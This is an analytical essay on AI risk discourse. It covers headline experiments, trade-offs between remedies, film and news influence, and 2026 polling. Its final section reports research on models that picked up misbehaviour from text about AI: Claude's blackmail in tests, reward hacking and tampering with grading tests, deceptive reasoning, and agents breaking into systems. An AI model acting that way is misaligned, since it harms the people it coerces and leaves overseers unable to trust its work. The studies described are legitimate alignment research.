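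Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

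The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. "First test" means February for the first two rows and May for the others.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
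| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both results in the first row are statistically clear, so the headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. If they had also distracted people, the other rows should show falls, but only the rated impact of immediate harms fell, by 0.42. That drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in June. The June repeat differed from the May study in that each participant rated all the statements instead of one of each kind. Every group in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

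This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than the experiments can show. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends two of its ten hearing days on extinction has only eight left for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as ever. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the study leaves open questions about funding, expertise, regulators' attention and how institutions set their agendas. Five headlines also tell us little about the effect of several years of coverage.

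Lawmakers' actions provide some evidence of whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. These examples show that extinction has not crowded out everything else, but they don't show how much more lawmakers would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned it. They also all predate the warnings of 2026. Sinha writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy debate that September, but this is his impression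 and not a measurement. Counting hearing days and grants before and after that month would be a better test.

Campaigners have their own reason to pay attention to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public campaigns, and that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

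### How threats and remedies affect one another

A race between AI developers raises several threats at once, though arguments about which threat deserves most attention tend to treat them as separate. Lawfare warns that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents hides the effect of competition. A company that cuts its testing from eight weeks to four has less time to find ways criminals might misuse its model and signs that the model is misaligned. If its government also removes rules to help it beat a foreign rival, the company gains power as well. Slowing the race could therefore reduce the risks of misuse, misalignment and corporate power together. RAND describes competition between countries as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale AI risk, so countries can compete on more than speed.

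Remedies can also work against each other. Keeping model weights closed makes misuse harder, but businesses that now download a free model would have to rent one from a few large developers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about government power. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, they argue, a government would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access to closed models too, which would give it a permanent say in what people may build and publish. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and they think restrictions would delay the spread by a few months at most.

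They compare this to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. The government imposed export controls and began a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption mainly protects its user, while people can also use a model that finds software flaws to attack others. But it shows that a restriction meant to improve security can hinder it.

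Monitoring users for signs of misuse creates a similar conflict. Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent users. The police would receive about 100,000 names, nearly all of them innocent people. A government that kept files on those people, or changed the settings to look for protesters, would have a powerful way to entrench itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that terrorist attacks with dynamite once helped expand FBI surveillance.

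Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks from any source. Measures such as repairing hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA give nobody new power over AI models. They do less to protect against a government that abuses its power, or an AI system far more capable than those defending against it. They are also much harder to put in place than a single order against a few companies, because they require many agencies to cooperate for years, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the US government does badly.

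Careful design can reduce some of these conflicts but not remove them. A law could require a judge's approval before officials search an AI company's user records, and require the company to delete them after 90 days. Both rules would protect dissidents but make it harder to investigate an attack that someone had spent a year planning.

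## How films, images and headlines affect priorities

Few voters or legislators compare threat models before deciding how much privacy to give up for protection against an attack. Many first encountered AI in a film or a newspaper story illustrated with a robot, and critics worry that this draws attention to takeover and away from less dramatic dangers. Fiction could have that effect through public opinion, journalism, officials or military thinking. The evidence is weak for public opinion and military thinking. It is somewhat better for officials, because two American presidents reacted to films before signing policies on related subjects. For journalism, there is good evidence of what editors print but little evidence of how it changes readers' priorities.

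### What the public takes from films

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about eight statements on what AI might do. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether it was likely to come true. The table gives the results for four statements.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
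|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |

The survey idea closest to a film takeover, computers becoming more powerful than people, was well known, but slightly fewer respondents worried about it than about losing work or human company. Even this overstates worry about the film version, because a computer can become more powerful than people without becoming conscious or turning on them. The survey also cannot separate the influence of films from that of news, since respondents could have heard the idea anywhere.

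Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words, as they would to a friend, 156 mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned fiction. Two of those 14 named *The Terminator*, while six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which is about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him. Cave and colleagues consider the 14 answers too few to support any conclusion. Films may well have contributed to the 156 mentions of robots, though, because people can absorb an image without remembering where it came from.

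Scholars of film often assume that films influence their audiences. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, argues that popular culture both reflects and shapes society, and reads *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and other films as warnings. Her evidence is mostly the films themselves, and a close reading cannot show what audiences believed after watching them.

Few experiments have used fiction. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet a humanlike robot after reading a short story about it, an information leaflet or nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. Fiction can therefore change how people feel about a machine, at least for a few minutes. The experiment did not measure which dangers people thought governments should deal with first.

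*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But the films may not have caused this opposition, because people who already distrust military robots may be more likely to watch such films. Among well-informed viewers, the link was stronger when popular culture came up in the survey before the questions about their opinions, so being reminded of a film may matter more than having once seen it.

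### Robots in the news

Cave and colleagues write that British tabloids frequently illustrate even innocuous AI stories with the T-800, the metal skeleton from the Terminator films. Newspapers also refer to the films in headlines. IBTimes UK used the headline *Rise of the Terminator* to introduce a survey that also asked about self-driving cars and household robots.

If these pictures strongly affected readers, the tabloids' main audience should be especially familiar with the idea that computers might become more powerful than people. Cave and colleagues were surprised to find the idea less familiar among people with lower incomes and less education (39%) than among other respondents (47%), though they did not ask which newspapers people read.

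Articles about AI tend to be less frightening than the pictures above them. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control had grown in recent years. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 articles from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Readers at that time were more likely to come away overestimating what a product could do than fearing Skynet. This coverage predates ChatGPT and the warnings of 2026, so the balance has probably changed.

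Better Images of AI, a collaboration that includes researchers and the BBC's research department, offers editors a free library of alternatives to the usual pictures of AI. Its guide advises against humanoid robots, glowing blue brains and human hands reaching towards mechanical ones. Such pictures hide the people who build and use AI, and a robot is a poor illustration of software that decides who gets a loan. The project makes a good case that the usual pictures are inaccurate. To show that they distort priorities, researchers would have to give two groups the same article with different pictures and ask each group which AI problems deserve public money.

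Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Their study is the closest test of whether robot pictures reduce that concern, but it used news headlines about real warnings, so it is only weak evidence about pictures.

### Two presidents at Camp David

If a film caused a policy, work on the policy should have started after someone influential saw the film, and the policy should address the danger the film depicts.

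In *WarGames* (1983), a teenage hacker connects to a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly launches them. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he retold the plot to advisers and members of Congress, and asked his top general whether it could happen. The general reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy on protecting government computers and communications.

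The order of events suggests that the film mattered, since Reagan probably would not have asked his question that week without it. But the concern was older than the film. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers, and President Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977. The film's writers consulted Ware, and it was apparently through their film that his warning first reached a president, sixteen years after he gave it. Reagan's directive would probably have come eventually, but the film seems to have brought it forward.

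The directive also addressed only the threat in *WarGames* that Reagan's officials already recognised, which was misuse. It was meant to keep out spies and intruders like the teenager. It did not deal with the decision to let a computer control the missiles, although that decision nearly ends the world in the film.

The link between film and policy is weaker in President Biden's case. In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched with him and said that if Biden had not already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden signed his executive order on AI that month.

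By the time the film opened in July 2023, the White House had already published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights and called in the heads of the leading AI companies. The same report says that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how AI can clone a voice. His order covered fraud, bias and jobs, which have little to do with the Entity. The film gave his staff a good story and may have added to his sense of urgency, but it did not start the policy or determine its contents.

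These two accounts also cannot show how often fiction influences government policy. Presidents watch many films, and people rarely write about the ones that don't affect policy.

### Terminators in military speech

American defence officials have used the Terminator films to make different arguments about military AI. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives two examples. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the moral problem of giving lethal force to a machine whose reasoning people cannot follow. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly.

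Selva's remark supports caution, while Work's could justify building such weapons first. Since the same film reference can support both positions, it probably wasn't the source of either man's opinion. The Pentagon had also issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, four years before Selva's phrase caught on.

Lieutenant General John Shanahan saw the association with science fiction as an obstacle to getting military AI adopted. He told Congress that people who had not seen the technology at work would dismiss it as "just science fiction".

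Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators encourages an arms race and hides more ordinary uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence and choosing targets. The first worry is plausible, because few people would want their side to be the one without such weapons. His own examples count against the second. Project Maven and the Pentagon's programme to connect its command systems were both about processing data, so officials who talked about killer robots were still funding the ordinary uses. The talk may have hidden those programmes from the public, but apparently not from the people who set the budget.

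In an earlier case, a film supplied a label but not the idea behind it. Reagan's plan for defence against nuclear missiles became known as "Star Wars" because critics used the name to make it sound fanciful. Reynolds notes that David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of the programme's panels, resigned in 1985 because he thought its software could not be trustworthy. His objection was about engineering and did not depend on the film.

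### Jobs, human control and extinction in the polls

By September 2026, most Americans took the danger of extinction from AI seriously. In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% called it very small or nonexistent, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. "Moderate" is too vague to compare with researchers' probabilities, but the 17% who answered "almost certain" are more pessimistic than most specialists in AI safety, whose median estimate earlier that year was 25%.

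In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Answers about the pace of AI varied more, largely because the polls asked different questions. Hendrix gives the wording of four of the five polls below, and The Express Tribune describes the options in Politico's poll.

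| Poll, 2026 | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | AI is "good enough" and development should pause, or development should continue | 48% pause |
| CBS News, September 16–18 | What companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", or should slow down until then | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
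| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked almost the same question within two weeks of each other, but support for stopping was two and a half times as high in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac's question mentioned "powerful" systems and a stop that would last only until someone had checked their safety, which is easier to support than an open-ended stop. The 22-point gap in combined support for stopping or slowing down is too large to be sampling error.

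People can worry about extinction without ranking it first. AP-NORC's list of priorities included jobs and human control, but not extinction. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Fortune adds that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. People who fear extinction may have favoured human control, but so may people who simply want a person to answer for a refused loan.

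In two polls that asked people to choose between two dangers, fewer chose the one closer to a film takeover. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption as the greater concern when the alternative was AI falling out of human control. Neither poll listed extinction as an option, which might have drawn more responses than "falling out of human control".

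Many people also worry about AI's owners, who play little part in the usual takeover plot. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power.

Jobs had been a leading worry for years. In a British survey described in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, while 36% saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. In the United States, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The April 2025 poll's headline finding was that Americans expected job losses but workers did not expect to lose their own jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of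 Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### News events or old films?

*The Terminator* was just as famous in 2024 as in 2026, so it cannot explain why opinion changed in between. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes had been improving before they worsened. In Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds* (2026), the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. Expectations of harm in work and education rose by similar amounts, so a new hit film could explain the change only if it had also made people much more worried about those areas.

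News is a better explanation, but most of the unease came before that summer's most dramatic events. In January, a Fox News poll had already found that 59% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Between March and September, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and insiders warned of extinction, yet the share of people who expected AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives went only from 55% to 53%. Those events may have done more to raise fears of extinction. Politico's poll began a day after Amodei's call for a slowdown made national news, so its figures may partly reflect that week's headlines.

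Politics and news also seem to explain differences between groups better than films do. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Supporters of both parties grew up with the same films, but President Trump had rejected a slowdown and Democrats were campaigning against him on the issue. Harris and Trump voters differed by only ten points on whether AI might destroy humanity. People under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, who were of cinema-going age when *The Terminator* came out.

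Films may still have had a slower effect, making people over decades quicker to believe researchers' warnings about rogue AI. Measuring this would require a comparison group that had never heard of the Terminator, which would be hard to find in the United States.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, combined a practical worry with a film reference. He was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, which he said people relate to. The film gave him a way to talk about AI getting out of hand.

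### Models that learn from stories about AI

Films and novels may also influence AI systems themselves. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, including plots, reviews and discussions of machines that rebel, and Anthropic blames such text for Claude's use of blackmail in tests.

A model can learn behaviour from a description alone. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on text stating that an invented chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When they asked a model to respond as Pangolin, it could answer in German, though its training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

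In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on descriptions of misconduct changes its behaviour. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one describing Claude as often exploiting flaws in its scoring and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set showed how to cheat. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and some tried to tamper with the tests that graded their code. Further training, similar to that used for commercial models, removed the worst of this behaviour.

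The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on data with varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made misaligned choices more common, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced them from 45% to 9% of test cases. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

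This is much stronger evidence than any study of human audiences, because the researchers controlled what the models read. But the models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and they chose between written options instead of acting in the world. The extra documents were also artificial, so the result does not show how much *2001* or *The Terminator* contributes. Besides fiction, a model's training text contains research papers and news reports about misaligned AI, possibly in greater numbers. If stories about hostile AI are harmful, safety researchers' warnings may be too, for the same reason.

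Anthropic has tested ways to reduce misconduct in older Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training on stories about AI behaving well reduced misconduct, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its misconduct to about zero on one test. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also reduced misconduct on it, but did not improve results in separate audits.

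That last result is a reason to be cautious about the others. The test consisted of fictional dilemmas, so a model might do well by recognising what kind of character fits the story. The remedies also don't show what caused the original fault, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To establish that stories led Claude to blackmail, Anthropic would have to train the same model again without them, which would be expensive.

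Stories about rogue AI explain the break-ins of summer 2026 less well. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded complex cheating, and such training could produce the same behaviour in a model that had never read those stories.

Novelists and screenwriters don't need to change their plots on this evidence. Developers choose their models' training data, and can leave out some stories about hostile machines or add examples of better behavior. Adding examples is probably safer where it works, because a model trained without any material on misaligned AI would be of little help to the people trying to prevent it.
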